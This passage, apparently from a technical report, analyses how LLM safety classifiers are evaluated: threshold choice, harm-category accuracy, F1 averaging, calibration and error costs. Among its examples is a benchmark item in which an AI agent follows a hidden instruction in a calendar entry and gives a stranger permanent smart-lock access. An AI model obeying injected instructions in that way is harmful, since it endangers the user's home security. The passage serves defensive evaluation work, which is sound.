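A third design, used in the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, has separate output layers for the harm score and the category. The threshold applies only to the harm score, so lowering it doesn't change how the categories are ranked. Every response that the classifier had already flagged keeps its category label, and any loss of category accuracy comes from the newly flagged responses.

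In the invented test set, the 81 correct labels therefore stay correct. The lower threshold adds 262 flags, 252 on safe responses and ten on harmful ones. The category layer labels four of the ten harmful responses correctly. If developers trained it only on harmful text, it cannot output "none of these".

Crop insurance has the same problem. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a two-stage system for photographs of maize in Kenya. One model judges whether the crop is damaged, and a specialist model identifies the damage as drought or weeds. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 raised the share of damaged crops detected from 92.9% to 97.4%, and the share of all photographs sent to the specialist from 77% to about 87%. Because the specialist learned damage types from damaged crops, it is likely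 to assign one to a healthy field sent to it by mistake. Testing the specialist on damaged crops alone would not reveal these errors.

A simple remedy in this design is to use two thresholds. The operator blocks everything above the zero-miss threshold but trusts the category only above the ordinary one. The 262 extra responses then go to a general queue without a category, which loses the four correct labels among them. The category queues keep their original 108 responses, 75% of them correctly labeled. A single-label classifier can also use two thresholds if it flags responses by their total harm probability.

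Llama Guard and similar guards work much like a gate followed by a category layer, except that they write category codes only after the word "unsafe". If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.15, the model would ordinarily write "safe" and stop. To get a category for a response flagged at that probability, the software has to insert "unsafe" and let the model continue, with no guarantee that the resulting category is accurate.

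Streaming guards are an exception to the claim that lowering the threshold doesn't change the categories of responses that were already flagged. A lower threshold can make the guard stop a response sooner, so the category is based on less text. A response that begins with household chemicals and turns into bomb-making might be labeled "drugs" if the guard stops it at the tenth sentence and "weapons" if it stops it at the twentieth.

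### Severity grades and the middle class

A classifier can assign severity grades by applying two cut-offs to one score. Text below the lower cut-off is safe, text above the upper one is harmful, and the rest goes into a middle class. Lowering only the upper cut-off moves text from the middle class to the harmful class, while lowering only the lower one moves text from the safe class to the middle class. The first change would not affect the results of a binary test that counts the middle class as harmful.

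*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used cut-offs of this kind to label training data for a Southeast Asian guard. An LLM rated each prompt, and each prompt with its response, ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). The average rating was the severity score, with "safe" below 0.33, "harmful" above 0.66 and "sensitive" in between.

A score of 0.5 may mean that the LLM chose the middle step all ten times, or that it chose "safe" five times and "harmful" five times. Mildly sensitive text and text that gets split ratings therefore both end up as "sensitive", and changing the cut-offs cannot separate them.

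The finished guards also have trouble with the middle severity level. Tasawong and colleagues compared several models' harm scores with people's severity ratings on a benchmark of prompts and responses about Southeast Asian cultural topics. Their own models separated the three levels better than Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did, but every model did poorly on the middle level, sensitive text. When the scores for sensitive and harmful text overlap, an operator who lowers the cut-off to catch the last harmful item also flags a lot of sensitive text.

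Li and colleagues' classifier sorts reasoning traces into safe, "potentially harmful" and harmful. The middle class covers traces that hint at a dangerous method without giving usable instructions. Its F1 was 82.4, compared with 93.0 for safe traces and 91.9 for harmful ones.

"Potentially harmful" sits between "safe" and "harmful", so the classifier can mislabel these traces in either direction. Those it called safe were often about deception and misinformation, where the judge needs outside knowledge. Those it called harmful were often cybersecurity material in an educational or simulated setting. A lower threshold would therefore probably reduce the errors on misinformation and increase those on cybersecurity.

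When Li and colleagues trained different sizes of the same base model, accuracy on the middle class, potentially harmful traces, rose from 65.4% with 0.5 billion parameters to 83.7% with 32 billion. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the classifier rather than the definition of the class.

### Strict and loose modes

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Qwen3Guard's middle grade, "controversial", was created. The developers split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to flag content and one inclined to let it pass. Each pair then labeled the other half, and the items on which the two models disagreed were labeled controversial. The grade therefore consists roughly of the items whose label changes between two operating points. Strict mode counts these items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so choosing a mode means choosing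 between those points.

*YuFeng-XGuard* includes a large comparison of the two modes. These are the binary F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on some of its test sets:

| Test set | Items | Loose | Strict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | Responses | 62.9 | 78.5 | +15.6 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 85.4 | 86.5 | +1.1 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 93.7 | 90.9 | −2.8 |
| XSTest | Responses | 89.3 | 82.2 | −7.1 |
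| RTP-LX (multilingual) | Responses | 87.1 | 78.9 | −8.2 |
| RTP-LX (multilingual) | Prompts | 48.9 | 84.8 | +35.9 |
| Aegis | Prompts | 81.8 | 88.7 | +6.9 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 81.3 | 63.7 | −17.6 |

Strict mode raises the average across the seven general response sets by only one point, from 82.6 to 83.6, but scores on individual sets rise and fall by much more. It loses on XSTest, as expected, because XSTest tests for exaggerated caution. More surprisingly, it gains 36 points on RTP-LX prompts but loses 8 on RTP-LX responses, so an operator who chose the mode based on prompt scores would have chosen the wrong one for an output guard.

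Even the direction of the change can differ between evaluations that use a dataset of the same name. On SafeRLHF responses, the Qwen3Guard developers measured 64.2 in loose mode and 70.5 in strict mode, a gain of about 6 points. In the table above, strict mode scores nearly 3 points lower than loose mode, and both scores are more than 20 points higher than the developers' results. The two teams probably drew different items from the dataset or converted its labels differently.

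Qwen3Guard's developers published average scores that use the better mode on each benchmark. That average is 90.0 on English prompts, but either mode used throughout would average about 86. On English responses the gap is small, with 83.9 for the published average and 83.6 for strict mode throughout. An operator has to pick a mode before knowing which one suits the traffic, so the single-mode averages are the fairer guide.

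*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, fairly objects that Qwen3Guard's two modes allow neither a separate policy for each category nor a continuous sensitivity setting. Its claim that Qwen3Guard's text output prevents threshold tuning seems too strong. Tasawong and colleagues used the model's probability for the harmful class as a continuous score to compute the area under its precision-recall curve. An operator with access to the model's token probabilities could set a threshold on the same score.

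Similar results from Li and colleagues suggest that neither mode comes close to zero misses. They tested their classifier, which has the same switch, on two samples of 300 ordinary responses, half of them harmful. The approximate counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Sample and mode | Misses in 150 | False alarms in 150 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, permissive | 51 | 10 | 0.764 |
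| BeaverTails, strict | 23 | 28 | 0.832 |
| WildGuard, permissive | 42 | 4 | 0.824 |
| WildGuard, strict | 18 | 27 | 0.854 |

Strict mode roughly halved the misses, but the classifier still let through 12% to 16% of the harmful responses. It had graded these "safe", the lowest grade, and strict mode can't catch them because it merges only the upper two grades.

All of these scores are binary, so they don't show what strict mode does to harm categories. In Qwen3Guard, strict mode only changes which grades count as unsafe, so the categories of items already graded unsafe should stay the same. The developers tested the categories, but only on items already known to be unsafe. No test has measured how well the model names the harm in the controversial text that strict mode adds.

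### A threshold sweep with four classes

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, come closest to measuring the effect across several thresholds, though they test the plans of AI agents rather than prompts or responses. NEXUS reads the list of tool calls an agent intends to make, then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision. Fixed rules do most of the detection. A learned risk score mainly decides between blocking and confirmation when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule.

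The researchers varied two thresholds on that score. Binary F1, which measures only how well the system separates plans that should be allowed from the rest, stayed between 0.949 and 0.953. Accuracy over the four classes ranged from 0.594 to 0.641. The system caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans at every setting, so none of the thresholds produced zero misses.

Using rules alone, without the risk score, NEXUS had the same F1 of 0.949 but a four-class accuracy of only 0.367. Adding the score moved 35 plans from confirmation to blocking, all correctly. These changes did not affect F1, because it is a binary measure that counts both actions as detections.

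The sweep is weak evidence about the best threshold. The test set has 128 synthetic plans generated from templates, and the difference between 0.594 and 0.641 is six plans. The 95% confidence interval at the best setting runs from 0.56 to 0.72, which covers the whole range.

The paper also gives two accuracies for its preferred setting, 0.641 in the text and 0.667 in a table. No whole number of correct plans out of 128 gives 0.667, but 42 out of 63 does, and 63 is the size of the validation set. The table's 0.651 for another setting matches 41 out of 63. The table seems to mix results from the two sets, and the difference between the two settings seems to be one correct plan.

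In a harder test of 200 plans, run at fixed thresholds, NEXUS never chose revision, one of the middle classes. Of the 40 plans that needed revision, it sent 25 for confirmation and allowed 15. It used confirmation for doubtful plans in general, including 35 of the 71 it should have blocked and 13 of the 35 safe ones. GPT-4o also had trouble telling the four classes apart on the same plans, with a binary F1 of 0.956 but a four-class accuracy of only 0.555.

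Hardly any published work measures how accurately output classifiers assign harm categories at different thresholds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) varied the threshold on both prompts and responses. The F1 of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked near a threshold of 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, which gives operators a reason to use a low threshold even if they can tolerate some misses. But the benchmark reports only binary precision, recall and F1 at these thresholds. Kezins and colleagues compared a balanced threshold with a zero-miss one, but their classifiers had no harm categories.

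Most developers could make the missing measurement with little extra work. If they save the harm score and category scores for each labeled test response, they can calculate all four measures used in the 1,000-response example at any threshold without running the classifier again.

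## Measuring how well a classifier names the kind of harm

Developers score harm categories in several ways, and the same labels can get 50% on one measure and 83% on another. An invented test has six harmful responses and three categories.

| Response | Right labels | Classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing email | Fraud | Fraud |
| A template for fake invoices | Fraud | Fraud |
| A cloned bank page that installs spyware | Fraud, hacking | Fraud |
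| Steps for breaking into a stranger's webcam | Hacking | Hacking, fraud |
| A program that steals passwords | Hacking | Hacking |
| Tips for hiding self-injury | Self-harm | None (safe) |

Exact-match accuracy is 3 in 6, or 50%. The bank page fails because it is missing one label, and the webcam steps fail because they have one extra label.

F1 for a single category c, written F1(c), is the usual 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) with only that category's counts. With K categories, the macro and micro averages are:

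Macro F1 = [F1(1) + … + F1(K)] / K

Micro F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

| Category | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Hacking | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| All counts pooled (micro F1) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Mean of the three categories (macro F1) | | | | 0.55 |

The difference between 0.77 and 0.55 comes from one response, the self-injury tips, which make up a whole category.

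Some developers merge similar categories before they calculate accuracy. If fraud and hacking become "cybercrime", the classifier names the right category for five of the six responses, or 83%. These are the same five it caught, so merging has removed every wrong-category error from the score.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) use these macro and micro formulas in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work. They calculate both scores only over harmful items, to separate naming the category of harm from deciding whether an item is safe or unsafe.

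That separation is only partial. Safe items are excluded, so false alarms on them do not affect the score. If the invented classifier also labeled 100 safe responses as fraud, its fraud F1 over harmful items would stay at 0.86, while its fraud F1 over all responses would be 0.06. Misses still lower the score, as the self-injury tips show, so a classifier that flags too little can score low even if it correctly names the harm in everything it flags.

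Micro F1 is easy to inflate when one category dominates. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish classifier on a set of adversarial prompts, 97% of which involve crime. They point out that labeling every prompt "crime" and nothing else gives a micro F1 of 0.910. The same strategy would get a macro F1 of about 0.20 over the five categories.

Macro F1 is sensitive to small categories. Only four prompts in the same test are vulgar, so a classifier that catches three of them instead of two, with no false alarms, gains almost 0.04 in macro F1. Either average is hard to judge without the number of items in each category.

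### Why 46% and 83% can describe the same model

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that read a written policy and judge text against it. These are its results for the larger one, for the general model that OpenAI built it from, and for an internal classifier called Safety Reasoner:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy, internal set | F1, 2022 moderation set |
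|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% |

The scores of 46.3 and 82.9 come from different metrics and different texts, so the 37-point gap doesn't show how much worse the model does when it has to name the violated policy. The 46.3 is multi-policy accuracy, an exact-match score. The model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its decisions under all of them match the reference labels. The 82.9 is an F1 score, which drops only slightly with one wrong decision and doesn't count safe texts that the model correctly passes. The multi-policy texts are internal, while the F1 texts come from a public dataset that OpenAI released with a research paper in 2022.

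Exact match depends heavily on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't give. If the decisions were independent and equally accurate, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get about 46% of texts fully right with five policies. With ten policies, it would need to be right 93% of the time on each for the same result. A score of 46.3% is therefore compatible with fairly good individual decisions.

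Comparisons within a column are sound. Extra training on policies raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points over the general model, but raised F1 by only 2.5. Safety Reasoner leads gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 5.9 points on multi-policy accuracy and ties it on the 2022 set. Exact match may separate the models better because it leaves more room for improvement. The internal set may also favor models that OpenAI trained on similar policies.

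To find out how much lower a classifier scores when it must name the policy a text violates, an evaluator would have to calculate a safe-or-unsafe score and an exact-match score on the same texts.

### Misses and wrong categories

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by testing both categories and blocking on overlapping sets of prompts. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories, then trained much smaller classifiers to reproduce those labels, a method called distillation. None of their tests used responses.

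On 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, the large model had a macro F1 of 0.556 across categories. Three of the small language models it had taught scored close to 0.50, including DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters.

| Category | Test prompts | F1, Llama Guard 3 8B | F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
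| Self-harm | 100 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The researchers measured blocking on a larger set of 5,761 harmful prompts that includes these 1,176. Llama Guard blocked 73.6% of them, DistilBERT 77.1%, and a small generative model 70.8%. When a classifier mislabeled a harmful prompt, the most common wrong label was "safe", which was much more common than any neighboring category. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that making the classifiers more sensitive would fix most of the remaining errors but would cause more false alarms.

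Misses probably don't explain the whole problem. If Llama Guard had named the right category for every prompt it blocked, and had missed the same share of prompts in every category, its F1 would have been 0.85 in each category. Its macro F1 was between 0.55 and 0.59 on each of the three sets that make up the 5,761 prompts. Either the misses are concentrated in a few categories, or many blocked prompts got the wrong category, and most likely both. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed prompts, but the classifier may not name their categories correctly, as the 1,000-response example showed.

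### What merging does to a score

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the higher scores for a long list of categories. Its test mixes images, user requests about images, and responses. The largest guard model chose the right one of 15 harm categories for 2,990 of 3,900 items, or 76.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model, reached 73.3%.

The guard was most accurate on risky financial practices, labeling 88% correctly, and least accurate on false beliefs, at 53%. Its two most common confusions were labeling "unfair content" as toxic (26 items) and "fraud or deceptive action" as a violation of personal property (25 items). It also tended to label false beliefs as unfair or toxic.

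The two most common confusions together account for only 51 of the 910 errors. Both look like confusions between overlapping categories that could be merged at little loss. No other confusion occurred more than 25 times, so merging both pairs would raise accuracy to between 78.0% and 79.3%.

The 3,900 items also include 1,000 from the second-lowest of the dataset's five severity levels. Wang and colleagues give these items a harm category but count them as safe in their binary tests. Accuracy on just the items an operator would want to flag could therefore be higher or lower than 76.7%.

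Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) rely much more on merging categories in *AEGIS2.0*. They trained a guard on prompts and responses using 12 core harm categories and nine finer ones, and report category accuracy "as high as 94%", and 92.1% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. They counted a prediction as right if it fell within the same broad theme as the reference label because, they say, categories overlap, and profane text may also be hateful or violent.

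The reason for merging categories is fair, but merging can only raise a score. Random guessing among 12 equally common categories is right 8% of the time, and merging them into four equal themes raises that to 25%. The 94% is therefore hard to interpret without the list of themes, which the paper gives in an appendix, and it is not evidence that this guard names harms better than one that scores 76.7% on 15 separate categories.

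The reference labels for harmful responses may also have helped. Three LLMs judged each response, and Ghosh and colleagues kept every category that any of them named, which probably gave a prediction more categories it could match.

As further support, they compare how often the guard predicted each category with how often that category occurs in the data. The totals match well, but they can match even when individual labels are wrong. A classifier that labels 50 fraud items as hate and 50 hate items as fraud still gets both totals right.

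### When a wrong category matters

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) write in *PL-Guard* that a deployed classifier's first job is to distinguish safe from unsafe text, and that the specific kind of harm is useful for analysis but secondary in most applications. Their benchmark has 900 Polish texts, drawn from a collection of mostly LLM responses, with 200 safe texts and 50 for each of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories.

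They are right about a product that replaces every harmful answer with the same refusal. But an operator who needs the category can't rely on the binary score to pick a classifier, as their own results show:

| Classifier | Macro F1 over safe and unsafe | Macro F1 over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained on three datasets | 0.938 | 0.485 |
| HerBERT, a small Polish model, retrained on the same data | 0.935 | 0.663 |
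| PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard | 0.924 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4.1, given the category definitions | 0.827 | 0.783 |

The retrained Llama Guard is best at separating safe from unsafe content, but it scores 0.30 lower than GPT-4.1 at identifying the category of harm. HerBERT is almost as good as Llama Guard at the binary decision and much better at identifying categories, so it would be the natural choice for a product that needs both.

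Several uses depend on the category. If a chatbot shows a helpline number whenever its guard detects self-harm, a self-harm response labeled "violence" still gets blocked, but the user never sees the number. A service may be legally required to report child sexual abuse material but not adult pornography. An operator may suspend an account over weapons instructions but only issue a warning over profanity, so a wrong label leads to the wrong penalty. Ghosh and colleagues add that the software around a guard usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request.

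A taxonomy can be too coarse for this use even if the classifier applies it perfectly. The "sexual content" category of Cruz Filho and colleagues includes both explicit material about adults and child sexual abuse material. An F1 of 1.00 in that category wouldn't show whether the classifier can tell the two apart.

A more useful way to merge categories is by the action each one triggers. If fraud and property crime both lead to a block and a log entry, an evaluator can merge them, because confusing them doesn't change the action. Self-harm and violence should stay separate if only self-harm brings up the helpline, however often they occur together. The resulting score is the share of harmful responses that trigger the right action, which is closer to what the operator wants to know than accuracy over 15 categories or over broad themes.

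Sometimes a classifier that names the wrong category of harm still provides most of the safety benefit. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) had one LLM press a medical chatbot for unsafe advice over four turns. A classifier read each user message along with the conversation so far and chose among five kinds of medical risk and "benign". If it chose a risk, the software prefixed the message with a safety tag naming the category and the behavior expected of the chatbot.

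| Turn | Right category | Wrong harm category | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 30.5% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 44.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5% |

By the fourth turn, the classifier named the wrong risk for half the messages but still recognized nearly all of them as risky. The chatbot gave unsafe answers in 26.6% of the conversations at that turn, compared with 78.8% without the tags.

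Sheoran and Hao suggest that a wrong tag still gives partial protection, which seems likely because a tag that names the wrong medical risk still warns of danger. But they don't report separate results for right tags, wrong tags, and tags that name no category, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the category contributed.

The starting accuracy of 95.5%, which the paper attributes to GPT-4.1-mini, also looks doubtful. In the paper's separate test on single messages, that model named the right risk for only 88% of the harmful prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 95%. If GPT-4.1-mini started at 88%, the drop to 48.5% is smaller, though still severe.

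The same errors would make an audit misleading. Across the turns, two thirds of the wrong labels were "unlicensed practice", the category for questions such as which dose of a prescription drug to take. If that share held at the fourth turn, the classifier would have wrongly put about 155 of the 464 messages in this category, where only 97 belonged. Anyone who counted the labels would wrongly conclude that most of the messages asked for this kind of advice.

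### Finding the cause of a poor category score

Before looking for causes of a low category score, an evaluator should recalculate it using only the harmful outputs the classifier caught. If the score rises sharply, the classifier's main problem is misses, and better category definitions won't help much. If it stays low, several causes are possible, and each has its own check.

**Mismatched or overlapping definitions.** A classifier and a test may use different names for the same harm. When Mo and colleagues ran the published Llama Guard 3 8B on GuardZoo, it had an F1 of 69.9 for unsafe items but a micro F1 of 13.8 over GuardZoo's 15 categories. After training on GuardZoo's labels, those scores rose to 90.5 and 70.4. The category score rose by about 57 points and the binary score by about 21, so the published model's low category score was probably due in large part to its not having been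 trained on GuardZoo's taxonomy.

Categories can also overlap within one taxonomy. Wang and colleagues wrote search phrases for each kind of harm to find images for *SafeAtlas-VL*. Scenes of embezzlement appear under both "illegal activities" and "fraud or deceptive action". Plagiarized academic work appears under both "fraud or deceptive action" and "violation of personal property", two categories that their guard often confused.

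To check whether categories overlap, the evaluator can find pairs that the classifier confuses in both directions, then have people label those items using only the written definitions. If people also split over the pair, the definitions need rewriting, but if they agree with one another, the classifier is at fault.

Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the poor results in their weakest category, harmful advice, to how the category is defined. On their full set of prompts, F1 in this category was only about 0.20, and it was similarly poor for models of 4 million and 8 billion parameters. They argue that a failure shared by such different models must come from the category. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the small models learned from the large one's labels and would have inherited its mistakes. The category is still a plausible cause, since it covers bad medical, legal and financial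 advice as well as other harm that takes the form of advice, which overlaps with the crime category. Testing an unrelated classifier on the same prompts would help show whether the category is the cause.

In rare categories, too few test items make the score noisy, and too few training items make the classifier itself worse. A confidence interval shows the noise. Harmful advice, for example, has 76 test prompts, so a measured recall of 40% has a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. In GuardZoo, only 70 items have child abuse as their sole category. Mo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the items for testing, which would give this category 14 test items.

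A developer can check the training data by changing how much weight rare categories get and seeing whether the scores for those categories change. Cruz Filho and colleagues had only about 1,300 self-harm prompts in their corpus, so they gave errors on rare categories extra weight. When they removed the extra weight from one small classifier, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

An empty category can also distort macro F1, because the formula always divides by the full number of categories. RouteGuard, a system built by Mo and colleagues, passes each item to one or more specialist classifiers. On two datasets held out of training, its largest version had a micro F1 of 53.0 but a macro F1 of 30.4. Both datasets consist of ordinary text and chat, so they may contain few or no examples of categories such as "agent safety". The paper's list of specialists also leaves out terrorism and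 organized crime. If the list is complete, RouteGuard can never assign this category, and its macro F1 can't exceed 93.3.

**Single reference labels.** Many harmful texts fit several categories. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe items have more than one category. In one, an AI agent reads a calendar entry with a hidden instruction and gives a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The reference labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior. A test that allowed only one of these would mark a classifier wrong for choosing either of the others.

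Krasnodębska and colleagues suspect that PolyGuard-Qwen scored only 0.363 on categories because they counted only the first category it named. The model can name several, but their reference labels allow one per text. If PolyGuard-Qwen labels a response about spying on a rival candidate "privacy, elections" and the annotator chose "elections", the test counts an error.

To check the test, reviewers can look at a sample of predictions scored as wrong and judge whether each predicted label also fits the text. The sample should include some randomly chosen labels, to catch reviewers who accept everything. If reviewers accept many of the supposed errors, the test needs multiple reference labels per item.

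People often label the same text differently, so a classifier can't agree with all of them. The annotators for *AEGIS2.0* agreed about 74% of the time. For GuardZoo, three LLMs first labeled all 32,460 items. They disagreed about the verdict or the categories on 12,327 of them (38%), and Mo and colleagues had people settle those cases.

At least two people should label the same sample independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, to measure how often they disagree. Their agreement rate in each category is a rough ceiling on the classifier's measured accuracy. If two experts choose the same category for 75% of the items, a classifier that matches one of them on 76% has little room to improve on that test.

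High agreement between annotators can also be misleading. Three annotators for *PL-Guard* labeled the first 100 texts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single annotator labeled each remaining text. With 14 categories, 100 texts average at most about seven per category, too few to show whether people agree on a particular harm. The annotators also started from labels that Llama Guard had suggested, which may have drawn them toward the same answers.

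## Choosing an operating point when both errors have a cost

A threshold that misses nothing makes sense for few operators, because it assumes either that false alarms do no harm or that a miss would do unlimited harm. In practice, a false alarm blocks an answer somebody needed, and most misses do limited damage. An operator who can estimate the harm from each error, even roughly, can find the threshold with a short calculation.

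### The cost rule

Suppose a response has a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. The operator should therefore flag the response when

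p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, a response with a 2% chance of being harmful then has an expected loss of 1.98 if let through and 0.98 if flagged, so the operator should flag it, even though 49 out of 50 such responses are safe.

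As an operator gives more weight to misses, the threshold for flagging approaches zero. With unlimited weight, any chance of harm justifies a flag. No classifier can show that the chance is exactly zero, so the operator would have to flag every output, including harmless ones such as a soup recipe. An operator who calls a miss unacceptable but still runs the product has in practice given misses a finite weight.

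The rule can also be used in reverse: a threshold t on a true probability implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. If BERT's scores were true probabilities, its zero-miss threshold of 0.13 on the ToxiGen items would suit an operator who thinks a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

### Checking that a score is a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often responses turn out to be harmful, so that about 2% of the responses it scores at 0.02 are harmful. A classifier can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated. To check calibration, an operator can:

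1. Collect labeled responses that resemble live traffic and that nobody used to train the classifier.
2. Sort them into bins by score.
3. Compare the average score in each bin with the share of responses that are harmful.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of responses in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for safe).

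Neither measure is very informative about a threshold of 0.01. With ten equal bins, every score from 0 to 0.1 falls in the same bin, so the operator needs narrower bins near the threshold and many responses in them. If 10 of 1,000 responses with scores around 0.01 are harmful, the true rate could still be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Streaming guards need a different check because an unfinished response has no final label yet. *ProbGuard* (2026) samples 16 continuations of each response's opening and compares the predicted risk with a target based on those continuations.

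Poor calibration is common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose LLMs and dedicated guards on about 1,400 prompts, responses and statements with binary labels. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Dedicated guards did better on average, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards it tested, made comparatively many mistakes with over 90% confidence.

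The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T, chosen on labeled data. Hu's models needed T values from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 5, a raw score of 0.001 becomes 0.20. The order of the responses stays the same, so a zero-miss threshold changes but flags the same responses. A cost threshold of 0.01 flags different responses, because it now corresponds to a raw score of about one in ten billion. Software that rounds raw scores to four decimal places would make that threshold unusable.

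The correction also depends on the data. If half the calibration items are harmful but only 1% of live responses are, a score calibrated to 0.5 on those items corresponds to about a 0.01 probability of harm in live traffic. New kinds of input cause further errors. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) rescaled the scores of a small classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an LLM's input. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.57 on the main test.

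An operator can avoid calibration by trying every threshold on labeled data with the same mix of items as live traffic and adding up the cost of the errors at each one. The software library scikit-learn has a tool for this, and its documentation demonstrates it on loan applications where one error costs five times as much as the other. The data must still include enough harmful items with low scores to place a low threshold accurately.

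### When a classifier costs more than it saves

The same costs can be used to compare whole classifiers. Hu calculates a classifier's cost as the false alarm rate among safe items times the share of items that are safe, plus the miss rate among harmful items times the share that are harmful times the relative cost of a miss. The table applies this formula to two of Hu's models, assuming that 1% of responses are harmful. Costs are in false alarms per 100 responses.

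| Policy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% | 19 | 27 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 15 | 63 |
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | 10 | 99 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 99 | 99 |

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, using either model is worse than having no classifier. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, Qwen is clearly the best choice. The calculation slightly understates the value of classifiers because it uses each model's default decisions instead of a tuned threshold. It also assumes that harm would stay at 1% without a classifier, which is doubtful once users learn that the product blocks nothing.

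### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published the weights that Google DeepMind used in its research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their classifiers are probes, which are small models that read the internal activations of Gemini, Google's LLM. They tested only prompts, with binary labels, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of several error rates:

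- false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50
- misses had a weight of 5
- false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, had a weight of 2

The reason seems to be that attacks are very rare. The team wanted almost no ordinary prompts flagged, but could accept occasionally flagging a security question. However, according to the paper's list of datasets, the data for setting thresholds contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 would have affected the final test scores but not the thresholds.

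The weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss still counts for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms, and if one in 10,000 is, as much as about 1,000.

The team had first given misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. These are the results for the probe design they selected:

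| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 39.4% | 26.3% |

If one short prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the change adds about 60 false alarms for each extra attack caught. It is worthwhile if missing an attack is worse than raising that many false alarms. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the best weighted score, so the two columns may describe different probes as well as different thresholds.

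### When one miss could be catastrophic

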